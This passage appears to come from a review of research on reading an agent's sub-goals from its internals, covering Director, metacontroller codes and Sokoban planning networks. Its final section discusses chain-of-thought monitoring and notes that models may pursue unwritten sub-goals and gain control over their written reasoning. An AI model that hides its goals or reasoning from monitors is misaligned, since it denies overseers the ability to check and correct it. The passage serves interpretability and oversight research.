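A picture can also contain details that don't matter. The Crafter images show both the inventory and the surrounding landscape, and the researchers judged that the manager was mostly using the inventory. An observer who sees a tree and a higher wood count in the same image can't be sure whether the agent is aiming for both. The researchers suggest that future systems could let a manager specify only the relevant parts of the state.

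An observer may need some knowledge of the environment to interpret even a clear image. In another maze, the manager's goal was the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and teleports to a new place. An observer who didn't know this wouldn't understand why the agent was heading for it. The manager also often sets goals more than eight steps away and may replace them before the worker arrives, so the image may show where the agent is heading but not where it will be when the manager next chooses a goal.

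Director's design gives good reason to think its goals drive the worker's behaviour. In the standard version, the worker receives no task reward, so it has to learn from the manager's goals. Director still learned to reach the target in all four ant mazes, while the non-hierarchical agents failed in the larger ones. These results show that the goal vectors are useful, but not that the features visible in the images are the ones that drive the behaviour. A stronger test would change one feature of a goal, such as the amount of wood, and check whether the worker's behaviour changed to match.

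In a second version, the worker also learned from the task reward, which closed the remaining performance gap with DreamerV2, a strong non-hierarchical agent. But the worker could then pursue aims that did not appear in the goal images. As in FeUdal Networks, a design that improves performance can mean that the goals explain less of the agent's behaviour.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the images to investigate failures, or to monitor goals as the agent chooses them and intervene. The images are more useful for this than unexplained vectors, but an observer would need to know how much of each goal its image shows.

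### Finding sub-goals in a sequence model

FeUdal Networks and Director were designed with separate components to represent goals. Kobayashi and colleagues looked for sub-goals in networks without them. These networks learned to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured places in order.

One environment was a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, whose positions changed in every episode. Each of its four sub-goals was to visit a particular pair of colours in order. Each training task combined three of these pairs, in one of 16 sequences. In the other environment, a simulated ant moved between four coloured areas by controlling its eight joints, and reaching each colour was a separate sub-goal.

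#### Reading and steering the network

The researchers first trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the current sub-goal. In the grid, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle. Guessing among four equally common sub-goals would give 25%.

An accuracy of 50% is better than it may seem, because even a perfect observer would sometimes be wrong. At the start of a trip, an expert heading for a red cell may take the same steps as one heading for a green cell. The network can't distinguish the two targets until the routes separate, which would explain why the probes' confidence grew during a trip.

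The probes show that information about the experts' sub-goals is present, but not whether the network uses it to choose actions. To test this, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a separate controller for each sub-goal $g$. Each controller is a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

The network could complete new, longer sequences when the researchers switched between these controllers in the right order. Its success rate was high even though the test task in the grid had six pairs of colours, twice as many as any training task, and none of the five transitions between pairs had appeared in training.

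Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probes could identify the sub-goal from the middle through to the last layer. A layer where we can read a sub-goal may therefore be a poor place to change it. The controllers' success shows that small internal changes can direct the network towards a chosen sub-goal. Because the researchers trained the controllers separately from the probes, it does not show that these changes act on exactly the information the probes read.

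#### Learning when to switch

The next step was to do without sub-goal labels. The researchers froze the network and added a "metacontroller", which generates a controller from a short code, $z_t$. At every step, it proposes a new code, $\tilde z_t$, and a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

For example, suppose the code is a single number with an old value of 2 and a proposed value of 6. A gate of 0.05 gives 2.2, so the code hardly changes, while a gate of 1 replaces it with 6. The gate therefore works like an option's termination condition.

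The metacontroller learned to improve the network's predictions of the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information its codes carried. During training, the part that proposes codes received the expert's whole journey as input, including future steps. The gate received only the past, so it could still control when to switch codes when the future was unavailable.

The metacontroller was trained without being given the boundaries between sub-goals and without a direct penalty for switching. Even so, its gate stayed close to 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the expert changed sub-goals. The researchers describe the resulting division of the ant's journeys as "essentially perfect". An observer could therefore use the gate to tell when the sub-goal changed.

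The codes still had no names, so to interpret them the researchers generated random codes, watched which colour the ant reached, and recorded the code active when it arrived. They then used these codes in new situations. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching the target from 23% to 36%. In another test, the ant had to go straight from one object to another in an order that never occurred in training, and the right code raised its success rate from 10% to 24%.

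These interventions had an effect, but the ant still missed the target in most attempts. The researchers point out that the codes came from other layouts and a noisy sampling process. The results are much stronger evidence that the metacontroller can identify when a sub-goal changes than that a given code reliably produces a particular sub-goal.

When the researchers instead trained the metacontroller and the sequence model together, the gate switched once at the start of the journey and never again for most settings, a form of option collapse. The combined system could still learn to predict actions, but its codes no longer followed the sub-goals, so good predictions alone do not ensure that we can read a system's sub-goals. One possible explanation is that a frozen network forces the metacontroller to use the sub-goal information the network already contains, whereas two networks that learn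 together can find other ways to improve their predictions.

#### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The researchers then used the codes to learn harder tasks. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that used future information with a policy that chose codes based on past information. Each code stayed active until the gate triggered a new one. The agent received a reward of 1 if it completed the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

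The pretrained network had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a sequence by sampling ordinary actions. Reinforcement learning on those actions made no useful progress within a million episodes. CompILE, an earlier method for discovering options from recorded behaviour, also failed, as did the version whose two networks were trained together. Reinforcement learning on the metacontroller's codes reached a high success rate in both environments.

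In another comparison, the agent had to choose a new code at every step. Its success rate started relatively high but did not improve. This suggests that keeping a code for several steps helped the agent learn which choices led to success, as well as helping it explore. The result doesn't show whether a person could understand the codes, because an agent can learn equally well from codes that people can't interpret.

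#### How far the results might extend

Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were carefully controlled and that larger models and tasks need further study. The environments had at most eight coloured places, and the sub-goals were already present in the experts' behaviour. We don't know whether the gate would find equally clear divisions in behaviour that people had not organised around sub-goals.

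The metacontroller was better at discovering sub-goals when the demonstrations contained fewer random moves, so the researchers trained it on nearly optimal journeys. The sequence model still formed useful representations when the experts made random moves.

The researchers trained the metacontroller without labels, but they still needed labels to check the timing of the gate's switches, just as they had needed them to train the probes. In a system whose sub-goals nobody knows, we could see when the gate switched but would need other evidence that each switch marked a real change of sub-goal.

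### Plans in networks without a hierarchy

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied networks that learned to play by choosing single moves. The networks had memory and could do several rounds of computation before each move, but had no options, manager or separate world model.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the activity of an agent's network to predict what would happen at each square of an 8-by-8 board. One kind of probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. These probes were much more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so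 the network's activity must have contained information about the agent's future moves in a form that a linear probe could read.

The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the route for a box switched to a different target during the first few steps of an episode. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

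For the intervention test, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They used the probes' vectors to change the network's activity, marking the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and adding a direction that led onto the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these changes and after changes based on random vectors.

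| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong because the researchers used the same vectors to read the plan and to change it, and the agent followed the new route to a solution. The comparison with random changes was necessary because they sometimes had the same effect, especially on the agent's own route.

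In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of a similar network's plan without training probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number at a square means that a box there is likely to move right. The researchers identified 59 channels that represent the routes of boxes or the agent.

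Some of these channels represent moves more than ten steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push until the first is complete. An observer can then read a later part of the plan that doesn't affect the agent's next move.

To test whether the network needed these stored routes, the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from earlier steps. This reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels.

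They also changed channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for channels that represent box routes, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe. It worked most often, 99.7% of the time, for channels that represent only the next move. Those channels reveal little about a sub-goal, because many different sub-goals can require the same next move. The changes Bush and colleagues made are better evidence about longer-term aims, because they redirected the agent along a whole route.

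Probes for future moves need examples labelled with what the agent later did. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided training probes, but they still had to inspect every channel and could not find a clear meaning for 21 of them. The main results held in four other networks. In both studies, the search was easier because the networks kept information about each square in a matching position. It may be less obvious where to look in an agent that represents its surroundings differently.

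These networks have no options, so the identity test doesn't apply to them directly. A planned route from a box to a target still indicates an outcome the agent is working towards, and we could reasonably call "this box on that target" a sub-goal in a looser sense. But the network doesn't mark where one sub-goal ends and the next begins, so we could divide the same plan by box, by stretch of corridor or by single push.

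The Sokoban studies provide better evidence from interventions than the studies of FeUdal Networks and Director, even though the Sokoban agents don't have explicit goals and those two systems do. A hierarchy gives an observer a place to look for a sub-goal, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reading what an agent is trying to do.

### Written reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may state a sub-goal directly, as in "first I need to find the file that defines this function". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, a model may also pursue a sub-goal it doesn't write down.

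Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in text. Better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture improved the ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The researchers consider their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. We can check a written sub-goal against what the agent does next, but a sub-goal's absence from the text is only weak evidence that the agent isn't pursuing it.
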